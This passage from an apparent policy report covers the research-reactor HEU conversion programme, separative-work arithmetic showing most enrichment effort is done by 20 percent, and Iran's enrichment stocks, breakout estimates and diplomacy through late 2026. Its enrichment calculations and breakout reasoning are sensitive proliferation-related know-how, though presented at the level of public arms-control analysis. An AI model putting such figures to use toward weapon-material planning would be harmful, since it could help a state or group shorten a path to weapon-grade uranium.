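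The conditions without numbers caused much more trouble. Sponsors could judge for themselves whether a loss was "marginal", a fuel "suitable" or a core small enough for an experiment. Some of this flexibility was unavoidable. A flat ban on HEU would have closed BR2 and disrupted the supply of medical isotopes long before a replacement fuel was ready, and it would have given operators little reason to cooperate when their cooperation was needed. But the flexibility mostly benefited the reactors with the strongest claims to be special, which use the most HEU.

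The evaluators' definition of a significant reactor also excluded critical assemblies, because it required a power of at least 10 kilowatts. A critical assembly can hold a great deal of uranium while producing almost no power. Its fuel hardly burns, so it never becomes radioactive enough to deter a thief, and experimenters like it in small pieces that they can rearrange. The American programme later took on such facilities, including Kyoto's.

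The programme covers only civilian use, so it excludes naval reactors. NNSA replaces HEU fuel in research reactors, but the GAO notes that it also supplies HEU for some research reactors in the United States and abroad, and for the reactors in American submarines and aircraft carriers.

The programme also does not limit how much LEU anyone holds. Conversion increases the amount of uranium in use, because a converted core holds several times as much. This trade-off is worthwhile for a single research reactor because LEU is so much harder to use in a weapon, but the same reasoning does not extend to large stocks.

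In March 2026 Japan sent the United States 1.7 tonnes of HALEU from a closed critical assembly, in more than 18,000 coated pieces, according to NNSA's *DNN Sentinel* (2026). It was the largest international uranium shipment in the history of NNSA's material management office. The pieces were unirradiated, weighed under 100 grams each on average, and all met the programme's target. If they were all enriched to 19.75 percent, they contained about 336 kilograms of uranium-235 and together weighed more than twice the bare critical mass at that enrichment.

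## How much enrichment work is already done at 20 percent

Uranium enriched to 20 percent has already had about 90 percent of the enrichment work it needs to become weapon-grade. Ordinary reactor fuel at 4 percent has had about two-thirds. The legal line between LEU and HEU therefore comes very late in the process. This matters little to someone who can't enrich uranium, but a government with an enrichment plant and a stock of LEU would only have to do the remaining work to make it weapon-grade.

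### Why most of the work comes first

About 1 atom in 140 of natural uranium is uranium-235, so an enrichment plant starts with 139 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235. At 4 percent enrichment, 24 of those 139 atoms remain, and at 20 percent 4 remain, which means the plant has removed 135.

The World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, explains in its guide *Uranium Enrichment* that the later steps take little effort because the plant has less material to process as uranium-238 is removed. By its figures, a tonne of natural uranium becomes 120 to 130 kilograms of power reactor fuel or 26 kilograms of typical research reactor fuel.

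However, a kilogram of uranium doesn't get easier to enrich as its enrichment rises. A pass through a centrifuge multiplies the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by roughly the same small factor at any enrichment. Going from natural uranium to 20 percent raises that ratio about 35-fold, from 1:139 to 1:4, and going from 20 to 90 percent raises it another 36-fold, to 9:1. By this measure, 20 percent is about halfway. The second half takes little work because by then the plant is handling about a fiftieth of the uranium it started with.

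The number of uranium-238 atoms removed is therefore a poor measure of the work done. By 20 percent enrichment, the plant has removed 97 percent of the uranium-238 (135 atoms out of 139) but has done less than 97 percent of the work.

### How to calculate separative work

If F, P and T are the masses of a plant's feed, product and tails, and f, p and t are their enrichments, then two things have to balance. The total uranium must add up, and so must the uranium-235:

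- F = P + T
- F × f = P × p + T × t

Together these fix how much product the plant gets from its feed: P/F = (f − t)/(p − t). The separative work is the value of the two outputs minus the value of the feed:

- Work = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

Here V is the value function, which depends only on the enrichment x:

- V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

V measures how far a kilogram of uranium is from an even mix of the two isotopes. It is zero at 50 percent enrichment and rises towards infinity as the uranium approaches either pure isotope.

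Bernstein (2009), in *SWU for U and Me*, traces the unit to an unpublished 1941 paper by the physicist Paul Dirac. Klaus Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls, working on the British bomb project, developed the theory in 1942. They took the change in entropy, a measure of disorder, when a mixture separates very slightly. They divided it by x(1 − x), which reflects how many pairs of molecules contain one of each isotope, reasoning that effort spent on identical pairs achieves nothing. This leads to V, the simplest function whose second derivative is 1/(x²(1 − x)²). Bernstein, a physicist himself, admits that he could not see why an argument about pairs should apply to a centrifuge, which doesn't sort molecules in pairs.

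With V defined this way, a centrifuge does roughly the same amount of separative work in a year whether its gas is enriched to 1 percent or 50 percent. Analysts can therefore add up the work done at different enrichment levels and compare how much was done at each.

In this example, the feed is natural uranium at 0.711 percent, the tails are at 0.3 percent and the final product is at 90 percent. V is 4.87 for the feed and 5.77 for the tails. For each enrichment level, the table gives V for the product, how much of the original uranium is still in the product, and the share of the total work done by then. That share is the work from natural uranium to that level divided by the work from natural uranium to 90 percent, using the same amount of feed for both.

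| Enrichment of the product | V | Share of the original mass | Share of the work done |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 percent | 2.92 | 11.1 percent | 66 percent |
| 5 percent | 2.65 | 8.7 percent | 71 percent |
| 10 percent | 1.76 | 4.2 percent | 83 percent |
| 20 percent | 0.83 | 2.1 percent | 90 percent |
| 60 percent | 0.08 | 0.7 percent | 98 percent |
| 90 percent | 1.76 | 0.5 percent | 100 percent |

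Half of the work of enriching uranium to 90 percent is done by the time it reaches about 2.2 percent, which is still too low for most power reactors. The step from 4 to 20 percent accounts for about 24 percent of the total work, and the step from 20 to 90 percent accounts for less than 10 percent.

V is lower for the product than for the feed at every level in the table. In this accounting, nearly all the added value is in the tails, because they are purer uranium-238 than the feed and there is so much of them. The amount of work therefore depends heavily on how thoroughly the plant strips them of uranium-235.

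### What happens when the tails change

Plant operators choose their tails level according to prices. They leave more uranium-235 in the tails when natural uranium is cheap and enrichment is expensive, and extract more when enrichment is cheap. *On Enriched Uranium and (Iranian) Nuclear Bombs*, a May 2026 explainer by the physicist Holdren, gives the usual range as 0.2 to 0.4 percent. The World Nuclear Association reports that Russian plants normally go down to 0.1 percent.

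Bernstein (2010), in *Another Dirac*, calculates that raising the tails assay from 0.25 to 0.5 percent cuts the work of making 95 percent uranium from natural uranium by about a quarter. By the balance equations, this change also more than doubles the natural uranium needed.

The share of the work done at each level changes much less, because the tails level affects the early and late steps together:

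| Tails | Work done at 4 percent | Work done at 20 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 70 percent | 92 percent |
| 0.2 percent | 68 percent | 91 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 66 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.4 percent | 65 percent | 90 percent |
| 0.5 percent | 64 percent | 89 percent |

The 90 percent figure therefore holds for any plausible tails level, as long as the plant uses the same level throughout. But a government that already has LEU might care more about speed than about conserving uranium, and could leave richer tails in the later steps. It would get less weapon-grade uranium from its stock, but each kilogram would take less work, so more than 90 percent of the work would already be done.

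### Published figures

Most published figures agree with this calculation. *A Little Enrichment Goes a Long Way* (2019), a graphic by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, puts 70 percent of the work before 5 percent enrichment, another 20 percent between 5 and 20 percent enrichment, and the last 10 percent between 20 and 90 percent enrichment. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation also says about 90 percent of the work is done by the 20 percent line, and gives this as the simple reason the line matters. Bernstein's 2010 figures, for 95 percent product and 0.25 percent tails, come to 69 percent of the work by 4.4 percent enrichment and 90 percent by 19.9 percent enrichment. Holdren gets 71 percent by 5 percent enrichment.

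Iran Watch's *Iran Moves Closer to a Bomb* puts the share of the work needed to reach weapons-grade uranium at 90 percent for uranium already enriched to 19.75 percent and 70 percent for uranium enriched to 3.5 percent. The 70 percent figure is somewhat high. With constant tails, the separative work formula gives 63 percent if the tails are at 0.3 percent and 67 percent if they are at 0.1 percent, so a share of 70 percent would require richer tails in the later steps.

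Estimates differ similarly at 60 percent enrichment, where Holdren estimates that 97 percent of the work is done and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation estimates about 99 percent. Holdren assumes 0.3 percent tails throughout, whereas the Center's lower estimate of the remaining work makes sense only if the last step leaves much richer tails. The Center's figure leaves about 1 percent of the work to do, less than half of Holdren's 3 percent. The remaining work matters more than the completed work for judging how close a government is to weapon-grade uranium.

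Iran Times' *Why 20% enrichment scares* wrongly claims that a country at 20 percent has already expended 97 percent of the effort. The newspaper starts from 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 993 of them uranium-238, and the 97 percent matches the share of discarded atoms. The Washington Institute's *The Uranium Enrichment Process* (2023) gives the same count without converting it to a percentage of effort. The plant removes 860 atoms, then 105, then 23 and finally 4, which leaves one atom of uranium-238 for every seven of uranium-235. The first two removals, which bring the uranium to 20 percent, account for 965 of the 992 atoms removed, or 97 percent.

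NTI's graphic could lead readers to the same mistake, because it prints the atom counts beside its effort percentages. A reader who used only the atom counts would conclude that 87 percent of the effort comes before 5 percent enrichment, but NTI gives 70 percent.

### Why a lower line would not solve the problem

Lowering the limit to between 10 and 12 percent, as Kemp and colleagues propose, would still let holders of LEU do almost as much of the enrichment work as they can now, because about 83 percent of it is already done at 10 percent enrichment and about 85 percent at 12 percent. Their proposal may still be right as a judgement about which uranium someone could use in a weapon. For the limit to fall before half the work is done, it would have to be near 2 percent, and nearly all the fuel in the world's power reactors would be above it.

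The share of enrichment work done also does not jump at the 20 percent line. Going from 19.75 to 20 percent enrichment adds about a tenth of a percentage point to it.

An inspector has good reason to care whether a stock of LEU is at 4 or 19 percent. About a third of the work of reaching weapon grade remains at 4 percent, compared with about a tenth at 20 percent. A given plant would therefore need about three and a half times as long to make the same amount of weapon-grade uranium from ordinary reactor fuel as from 20 percent uranium, and more than five times as much starting material.

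The IAEA classifies both natural uranium and uranium enriched to 19.75 percent as indirect-use material. It estimates the same time for turning either into weapon components, even though the 19.75 percent material has already had 90 percent of the enrichment work. The categories were not designed to measure how much of that work has been done.

The significant quantity for LEU also doesn't account for enrichment work. It is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 whether the uranium is enriched to 4 percent or 19.75 percent. If a government enriched one significant quantity of each to 90 percent, leaving tails of 0.3 percent, it would get similar amounts of weapon-grade uranium, but the 19.75 percent stock would take only about 30 percent as much work.

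### Research reactor fuel in the hands of someone who can enrich

Glaser's comparison of research reactor fuels, which favoured enrichment of about 15 to 20 percent, assumed that the fuel's holder could not enrich uranium. In a second calculation, Glaser assumed the holder had a small enrichment capability, on the scale of a laboratory or pilot plant. The holder diverts a year's fuel for the model 30-megawatt reactor, enriches as much of it as possible to 93 percent, and recovers the plutonium from the spent fuel. The holder can use the available enrichment work on fresh fuel, spent fuel or both, and Glaser's totals are for the best option he considered.

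The index below again counts critical masses, but only of uranium that has reached 93 percent. The first column of results is for the smallest amount of separative work Glaser considered, and the others are for two, four and eight times as much.

| Enrichment of the fuel | Smallest amount | Twice as much | Four times | Eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.91 | 1.06 |
| 10 percent | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.99 |
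| 19.75 percent | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 1.20 |
| 30 percent | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 1.49 |
| 45 percent | 0.45 | 0.73 | 1.23 | 1.94 |
| 93 percent | 3.10 | 3.41 | 3.78 | 4.03 |

With the smallest amount of enrichment work, 19.75 percent and 30 percent fuel are practically tied as the least valuable to the holder among the fuels Glaser tested. With twice that amount, 19.75 percent fuel is clearly the least valuable. With four times the smallest amount, 10 percent fuel is the least valuable, and with eight times, even 5 percent fuel is less valuable than 19.75 percent fuel.

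The minimum moves down because extra work adds more value to 19.75 percent fuel than to less enriched fuel. The index for 19.75 percent fuel triples between the first column and the last, while the index for 5 percent fuel rises by only a third. Most of the value of 5 percent fuel is in its plutonium, which needs no enrichment. The indexes for 30 and 45 percent fuel rise even more, roughly fourfold. Weapon-grade fuel gains proportionally little because the fresh fuel is already at 93 percent, so the extra work can only improve what is left in the spent fuel.

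Weapon-grade fuel is still the worst choice in every column, but its disadvantage shrinks. In the first column it is nearly eight times as valuable to the holder as 19.75 percent fuel, and in the last it is a little over three times as valuable. Glaser continued the calculation up to 64 times the smallest amount. With that much fuel, the holder could get more than 90 percent of the maximum value from any enrichment above 20 percent, and Glaser concluded that the difference between LEU and HEU was no longer significant.

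The difference between the two fuels narrows because the reactor uses almost the same amount of uranium-235 each year with either one, about 27 kilograms with 19.75 percent fuel and 28 kilograms with weapon-grade fuel. In low-enriched fuel, the uranium-235 is harder to use in a weapon because it is mixed with more uranium-238, but a holder with enough enrichment capacity can remove most of the uranium-238.

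The enrichment capacity required is small by industrial standards. The largest amount of work Glaser considered is less than a thousandth of what the new capacity at Urenco USA's plant will be able to do in a year. Few governments have a plant that large, but one that does could treat research reactor fuel above and below the 20 percent line as much the same.

Glaser points out that such a government might have no reason to use the fuel. It could instead enrich natural uranium it had never declared to inspectors and leave alone its research reactor fuel, which is presumably under safeguards. Conversion to LEU is therefore most useful against holders with little or no enrichment capacity.

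### What separative work leaves out

How long the remaining work will take depends on how many centrifuges the holder has and how good they are, and can't be worked out from the share already done. Two governments with identical stocks of LEU can therefore be weeks or years apart in finishing it. Analysts who estimate breakout times have to account for both the stock and the enrichment capacity.

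Real plants are also less efficient than the formula assumes. Bernstein describes the value function as giving the minimum work and compares it to the theoretical limit on a heat engine's efficiency. Glaser expects a very small plant to lose part of its work by remixing uranium it has already separated, which would moderately lengthen the job. These losses could make the last 10 percent of the work take more than 10 percent of the effort.

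Centrifuges enrich uranium hexafluoride, a gas, but a reactor operator's LEU is usually in solid fuel. To enrich it further, the holder would first have to recover the uranium and convert it back to hexafluoride, which takes time and a suitable chemical plant. LEU still stored as hexafluoride at an enrichment site is therefore a much more immediate concern than the same quantity in fuel plates, though the same separative work went into both.

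The calculation also doesn't account for secrecy. If a government used a declared plant to go beyond its usual enrichment, inspectors might notice. A hidden plant would avoid this, and it could be smaller if it started from LEU, because there would be less enrichment work to do. But the government would have to remove the LEU from a safeguarded store without being caught. Whether it could both build the plant and move the LEU undetected depends on the inspections and on its record of building in secret.

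After producing weapon-grade uranium, a country must also build the weapon. Holdren reports that respectable estimates of how long this would take Iran range from a month to a year. That uncertainty can be larger than the time saved by starting enrichment from 20 percent rather than 5 percent.

The work already done on 19.75 percent uranium does not help a thief who cannot enrich it further. The obstacle for that thief is the very large mass an explosive would require, so the right question is whether the material is usable as it is, which the 20 percent line is meant to address. The exception is a thief who can sell the uranium to a government with centrifuges, which would then have only the remaining enrichment to do.

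## Limits on stocks and enrichment capacity in the case of Iran

Under the 2015 nuclear agreement, Iran accepted limits on how much enriched uranium it could hold, how many centrifuges it could run, and how far it could enrich. The Obama administration estimated that these limits together raised Iran's breakout time from two or three months to at least a year. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran gradually stopped complying. By June 2025 Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent. Israel and the United States then bombed its enrichment plants, and inspectors have not been able to check the uranium since.

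### What goes into a breakout time

Breakout time is the estimated time a state would need to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for one weapon with its present stock and enrichment capacity. Analysts must assume how much uranium one weapon takes. The Institute for Science and International Security (2024), a Washington research group that publishes estimates for Iran, assumes 25 kilograms of weapon-grade uranium.

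The estimate then depends on the size of the stock, its enrichment level, and the installed enrichment capacity. Doubling the capacity roughly halves the time needed for the same work. The stock's enrichment level determines how much of the work remains, which is about a third at 4 percent and a tenth at 20 percent.

The size of the stock matters because enriching LEU for a weapon takes less work than enriching natural uranium. If the LEU runs out before the plant has produced enough for a weapon, the plant has to produce the rest from natural uranium. Once the stock is large enough for one weapon, adding to it mainly shortens the time needed to produce material for a second and a third.

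Negotiators can trade these inputs against one another. A state can keep more centrifuges with the same breakout time if it gives up some of its stock. Negotiators cannot calculate breakout time from a limit on enrichment level alone, because a state can stay below that limit while adding centrifuges and building up its stock.

### Nearly 20 percent for a research reactor

Iran's reason for enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent was to fuel the Tehran Research Reactor, a 5-megawatt reactor that the United States supplied in the 1960s. The reactor originally ran on HEU, but Argentina later helped convert it to fuel enriched to just below 20 percent, which met the international target for conversion.

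By 2009 the Argentine fuel was running low, and Iran asked the IAEA to help it find a supplier. In October that year the United States, France and Russia backed a swap in which Iran would send 1,200 kilograms of its LEU abroad, about three-quarters of what it had, and receive finished reactor fuel. The remaining LEU would have been too little for a weapon even after further enrichment. The plan failed because the parties could not agree on when and where to make the exchange, and in February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20 percent itself.

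Legally the product was still LEU, and the reactor did make medical isotopes, but foreign governments had reasons to be alarmed. Each kilogram now needed much less further enrichment to reach weapon grade. Iran did not yet know how to make the reactor's fuel plates, so it couldn't use the material it was producing. In 2011 it moved this enrichment to Fordow, a plant inside a mountain that it had disclosed to the IAEA only in 2009, shortly before Western leaders announced that they knew about it.

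The quantity also grew beyond what the purpose required. By early 2014 Iran had made about 300 kilograms of uranium enriched to this level. Scaling down Glaser's 30-megawatt model reactor suggests that a 5-megawatt reactor would use roughly 23 kilograms a year, so Iran had made more than a decade's supply.

Foreign governments' reactions at the time depended on Iran's stocks at least as much as on the enrichment level. In May 2010 Brazil and Turkey persuaded Iran to accept a swap of the same 1,200 kilograms, but Western governments turned it down. Iran's stock had grown, so 1,200 kilograms was now only about half of it, and Iran meant to go on enriching to nearly 20 percent. In 2012 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, asked the United Nations to draw a "red line" before Iran had enough uranium at this intermediate level for a weapon. Iran kept its stock of nearly 20 percent gas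 below the limit analysts inferred from his speech, partly by converting some of it to oxide for reactor fuel.

An interim agreement in November 2013 stopped Iran from enriching uranium above 5 percent. Iran then diluted about half of its uranium gas enriched to nearly 20 percent and converted the rest to oxide.

### How the 2015 limits worked together

Iran signed up to the full agreement, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, in July 2015 with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Its main limits on enrichment were as follows:

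| | Before | Under the agreement | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest enrichment | Nearly 20 percent, until January 2014 | 3.67 percent | 15 years |
| Stock of enriched uranium | About 10 tonnes | 300 kg of hexafluoride gas, or 203 kg of uranium | 15 years |
| Installed centrifuges | About 19,000 | 6,104, with 5,060 allowed to enrich uranium | 10 years |
| Enrichment at Fordow | Yes | None | 15 years |

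The 3.67 percent ceiling allowed Iran to make power reactor fuel but left more than a third of the enrichment work needed to reach weapon grade still to be done. Iran could buy finished fuel abroad for the Tehran reactor, so it no longer had a civilian reason to enrich further. But a ceiling alone would not have stopped Iran from stockpiling tonnes of power reactor fuel and enriching it later.

The stock cap limited Iran to 203 kilograms of uranium at 3.67 percent, which contains only 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the IAEA's significant quantity for HEU. Iran would therefore have had to produce most of the material for a first weapon from natural uranium. The 7.4 kilograms is also close to the 6 kilograms of uranium-235 that Hafstad would have let a country hold in 1954, although he was writing about fuel at 20 percent.

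The limit on centrifuges then made that long job slow. The 5,060 machines were all of Iran's oldest and weakest type, and far fewer advanced machines could have done the same work. Without a stock cap, the centrifuge limit would have been weaker, because even a small plant can finish the job fairly soon if it starts with plenty of LEU.

A year's breakout time was meant to let other governments respond if Iran broke the limits, but the year would start when Iran began to cheat, even if no one noticed. Iran therefore agreed to inspections that went well beyond its enrichment plants. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) lists commitments covering the manufacture of centrifuges, the supply of uranium ore concentrate, and activities that could contribute to designing a nuclear explosive. The IAEA continuously monitored the equipment that made rotor tubes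 and bellows, two centrifuge components. Iran also applied the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more information and more places than ordinary safeguards do.

Critics of the agreement objected most to its expiry dates. The limit on centrifuge numbers was due to end in January 2026, and the enrichment ceiling and stock cap five years later. President Obama said in a 2015 radio interview that by the last years of these limits, breakout time would have shrunk almost to zero. Supporters answered that inspections would last longer than the limits, with monitoring of centrifuge production for 20 years and of ore concentrate for 25. The longer monitoring was a real benefit, but inspectors can only report a breakout, and their report may come too late if the breakout takes a few days.

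### The move to 60 percent

The limits broke down before they were due to expire. President Trump announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. Iran began abandoning its commitments step by step exactly a year later, according to the IAEA, and had stopped implementing them altogether by 23 February 2021. It resumed enriching to 20 percent in January 2021 and began enriching to 60 percent in April, after sabotage at Natanz, its main enrichment site.

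Iranian officials said the 60 percent uranium was for making medical isotopes, but other producers were giving up HEU for that purpose, and the quantities Iran made were hard to explain as medical supplies. Once uranium is enriched to 60 percent, about 2 percent of the work needed to reach weapon grade remains. In November 2024 the Institute for Science and International Security estimated that Iran could make enough weapon-grade uranium for a first weapon in a week or less, using only part of its 60 percent stock and a small part of its plant.

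That is shorter than the normal interval between inspections. Under IAEA guidelines, inspectors should verify a stock of HEU once a month, according to Reuters (2025). They were visiting some Iranian plants more often, but the institute warned that they might not detect a breakout promptly if Iran delayed their access.

Iran is not known to have enriched any of this stock to weapon grade in the seven months between that estimate and Israel's attack in June 2025. Breakout time measures how quickly a government could act, not whether it intends to.

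The IAEA estimated Iran's stock for 13 June 2025, the day of the attack. The table shows the uranium held as hexafluoride gas, which centrifuges can use directly. The last column is calculated as if all the uranium in each group were at the top of its range.

| Enrichment | Uranium | Uranium-235, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 2 percent | 2,391 kg | 48 kg |
| Up to 5 percent | 6,024 kg | 301 kg |
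| Up to 20 percent | 184 kg | 37 kg |
| Up to 60 percent | 441 kg | 265 kg |

The 60 percent uranium drew nearly all the attention, and it mattered most for a quick breakout. But the ordinary LEU, enriched to 5 percent or less, may have contained more uranium-235. With another 834 kilograms in other forms, the total came to almost 9.9 tonnes, nearly fifty times the 2015 cap. If Iran had given up everything above 5 percent, the remaining uranium would have been within a common civilian enrichment level, but the stock would still have been far over the cap.

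Iran's enrichment capacity had also grown. Before the attack, Iran had more than 20,000 centrifuges, including several advanced types, installed at its three declared enrichment plants. The old limit was 6,104.

### The strikes of June 2025 and the end of inspections

Israel attacked Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. The IAEA concluded from satellite pictures that the main plant at Natanz had suffered extensive damage and that Fordow had probably suffered "very significant damage". The attacks also hit workshops that made centrifuge components and a plant where Iran could convert uranium to metal.

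The day before the war, Iran told the IAEA about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors had arranged to visit it on 13 June but had to cancel, and they still don't know exactly where it is.

In July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The two sides met in Cairo that September and agreed on a way to resume inspections, but Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) reported that the agency had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent before the war. The agency could no longer give "any information on the current size, composition or whereabouts" of the enriched stock. It also could not give this information for Iran's centrifuges, which inspectors had been unable to track properly since 2021.

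Every input to a breakout estimate is therefore uncertain. The strikes almost certainly lengthened Iran's breakout time, because they wrecked the known enrichment plants. Al-Monitor's *US enrichment stance unclear as Vance urges 'meaningful' Iran cuts* (2026) reports that the strikes brought enrichment to a standstill. But if the 60 percent uranium survived, Iran would need only a small plant to enrich it to weapons grade.

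### The war and the memorandum of 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of indirect talks in Geneva. Iran struck back at targets that included Gulf states and closed the Strait of Hormuz, a major route for oil. Pakistan helped arrange a ceasefire in April, and on 17 June the American and Iranian presidents signed a 14-paragraph memorandum of understanding.

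The memorandum, printed in Arab News' *FULL TEXT* (2026), commits Iran not to procure or develop nuclear weapons. The two sides would agree on what to do with the enriched stock, with the minimum being "down-blending on site", or diluting it with uranium of lower enrichment, under IAEA supervision. They left enrichment itself to a final deal, which they were to negotiate within 60 days. In the meantime, Iran would keep its programme at the "status quo".

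The memorandum doesn't specify an enrichment level for the diluted uranium or limit how much Iran may keep, and both matter. If Iran diluted its 441 kilograms of 60 percent uranium with natural uranium to 19.75 percent, it would have nearly 1.4 tonnes of what is legally LEU, with 90 percent of the enrichment work already done. Diluting it to 3.67 percent would undo much more of that work but leave about 8.8 tonnes, over forty times the 2015 stock cap. This helps explain why the Trump administration appears to want the diluted uranium shipped out of the country, while Iran wants to keep it (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*).

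In an article excerpted in the Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/25/26* (2026), Sahil Shah argued that nobody could verify the freeze until both governments agreed on what Iran's programme currently consisted of. James Acton, a physicist at Carnegie, thought the negotiators had used imprecision to hide their disagreements. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), he warned that the new deal might fail as earlier ones had.

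The ceasefire broke down within two weeks of the announcement, though talks continued. American officials said inspections would resume soon, but Iran's deputy foreign minister said Iran had no plan to allow access to the bombed sites or the nuclear material before a final agreement. The 60 days ended in August without a final agreement, according to Davenport (2026) in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*.

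### The position in December 2026

On 12 November 2026, Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran and told Vice President Vance, who had been leading the diplomacy, to concentrate on domestic matters. The next day, according to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), the IAEA again asked Iran for design information on the new Isfahan plant. The IAEA also reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the Isfahan tunnels where Iran is believed to keep its uranium enriched to 20 and 60 percent. The Association presumes inspectors fear that Iran could be moving some of this uranium to the new plant.

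*IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) cites a senior diplomat who said the plant's location and condition were unknown, though other diplomats believe it is in the same tunnel network. The plant may be wrecked or empty, but a stock of 60 percent uranium near an uninspected enrichment plant is about the worst case for anyone relying on breakout time as a warning.

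Vance has stayed involved despite Trump's instruction. Ravid (2026) reports in *Scoop* that he met Qatari and Emirati officials on 3 December to coordinate messages to Tehran. No direct talks are planned, because Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade first. Trump has said he will not decide what to do next before the new year. The Arms Control Association writes that the memorandum ended the war in June, but Ravid describes continuing efforts to end it.

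### What breakout time leaves out

Breakout time covers only the production of weapon-grade uranium, although politicians and newspapers often treat it as the time needed to get a bomb. Building the weapon would take Iran another month to a year, according to the estimates Holdren cites.

Defenders of breakout time usually argue that outsiders have the best chance of seeing and stopping a weapons programme while it is producing the uranium. Enrichment takes large numbers of specialised machines and a supply of uranium that inspectors can weigh. Scientists can do much of the work on a weapon in ordinary laboratories and workshops, which are hard to find and easy to move. By the time inspectors found evidence of that work, they might have lost track of the uranium. This is a good reason to build an agreement around breakout time, but it does not justify using breakout time to forecast when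 a state will have a bomb.

Undeclared sites are a more serious difficulty, because they make estimates of breakout time too optimistic. Analysts calculate breakout time from the stocks and plants they know about, but a government that wanted a weapon might prefer to use a hidden plant. Negotiators addressed this in 2015 by having inspectors monitor the production of centrifuges and uranium. Since a hidden plant needs both, Iran would have had to conceal an entire supply chain.

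Monitoring now gives much less assurance about how many centrifuges Iran has. Iran stopped most monitoring of its centrifuge production in 2021, and in June 2022 it had the IAEA remove its remaining cameras and other equipment for the 2015 agreement. The IAEA says it will never be able to reconstruct what happened to centrifuge production in the meantime. Iran could have stored centrifuges that nobody outside the country has counted. The Institute for Science and International Security has named Pickaxe Mountain, a tunnel complex that inspectors have been unable to visit, as a place where Iran could rebuild its centrifuge programme.

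### What should replace the old limits

The strictest proposal is zero enrichment, under which Iran would have no enrichment programme. Inspectors who found a working centrifuge would not have to argue about its type or output, because any enrichment would be a violation. A ban on all enrichment is also suitable when nobody knows how many centrifuges Iran has, since a cap on declared machines does little about hidden ones. Iran can also buy reactor fuel abroad, as it does from Russia for its power station at Bushehr.

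Supporters disagree about how much Iran would have to destroy. In FDD Action's *Where Does U.S. Iran Policy Stand?* (2026), the analyst Andrea Stricker warned that leaving centrifuges idle instead of dismantling them might produce only a temporary setback. Trump had demanded a permanent ban, but in June 2026 he suggested that he would accept a 15-year suspension, while Iran wanted a shorter one. In October Vance asked only for a "meaningful" reduction in enrichment capacity, and it was unclear whether the United States still demanded zero.

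The legal position favours a ban on all enrichment in Iran. European governments triggered the return of earlier Security Council resolutions in September 2025, and the IAEA treats these in its reports as requiring Iran to suspend all enrichment. Iran, Russia and China deny that the resolutions are back in force.

American policy towards other countries makes the demand that Iran give up enrichment harder to defend. Mintz and Sharp (2026), in *Balancing global uranium enrichment needs and proliferation risks*, note that the Trump administration has supported a process towards enrichment in South Korea and seems ready to leave the option open for Saudi Arabia. The administration could reply that Iran's record is different because, according to the IAEA, it is the only state to have produced HEU while a non-nuclear-weapon member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But persuading Iran to give up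 enrichment permanently will be difficult if a regional rival is allowed to start.

A second group would return to a low enrichment ceiling combined with caps on stocks and enrichment capacity. Their best evidence is that the earlier limits worked while they were in force, and Iran kept to them for a year after the United States left the agreement. Iran is also more likely to agree to limits than to a ban. Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Iran MOU Is a Welcome Step* argues that bombing cannot remove Iran's ability to build a weapon, and that a verifiable agreement with clear benefits for Iran has the best chance of discouraging it from building one.

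Iran had made a roughly similar offer two days before the war. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Negotiators Were Ill-Prepared for Serious Nuclear Talks With Iran* describes a pause of several years, after which Iran would enrich uranium to fuel certain planned research reactors. Research reactors usually need fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, so such a programme would again put Iran's LEU close to weapon grade, as in 2010, unless stocks were tightly capped or Iran bought the fuel abroad.

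New caps would also have to be stricter than the old ones to give the same warning, because Iran has since learned to build better centrifuges and might be hiding some. David Kenneth Smith, whose commentary is summarised in Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, May and June 2026* (2026), argues that only sustained, intrusive monitoring based on the Additional Protocol can deter or expose a weapons effort. Iran, in turn, has reason to doubt that it would receive lasting sanctions relief. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of IAEA safeguards, says it would need firm guarantees that a president could not reimpose sanctions while it was complying (in Carnegie Endowment's *Proliferation News 6/30/26* (2026)).

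The usual compromise between these positions is a multinational plant. Several countries would own and run it together and share the fuel, so Iran could say that it took part in enrichment without controlling a plant. Foreign staff on site every day would notice changes that inspectors might miss between visits. The arrangement could also cover Saudi Arabia and other Gulf states, so that Iran and its neighbours followed the same rules. Urenco, which Britain, the Netherlands and Germany set up in 1971, is a precedent.

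American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium in 2025 but could not agree on where it would enrich uranium. Iran insisted on its own territory. A plant there would give it practical control in a crisis, because it could expel the foreign staff and keep the machines. If the plant were elsewhere, Iran would have to trust its partners to deliver. It is wary of doing so because it bought a stake in the French enrichment company Eurodif in the 1970s and never received any enriched uranium. A consortium can also leak technology, as when the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from Urenco's Dutch operations in the 1970s. A partnership would therefore be safest if one country supplied sealed machines and the others had no access to the technology.

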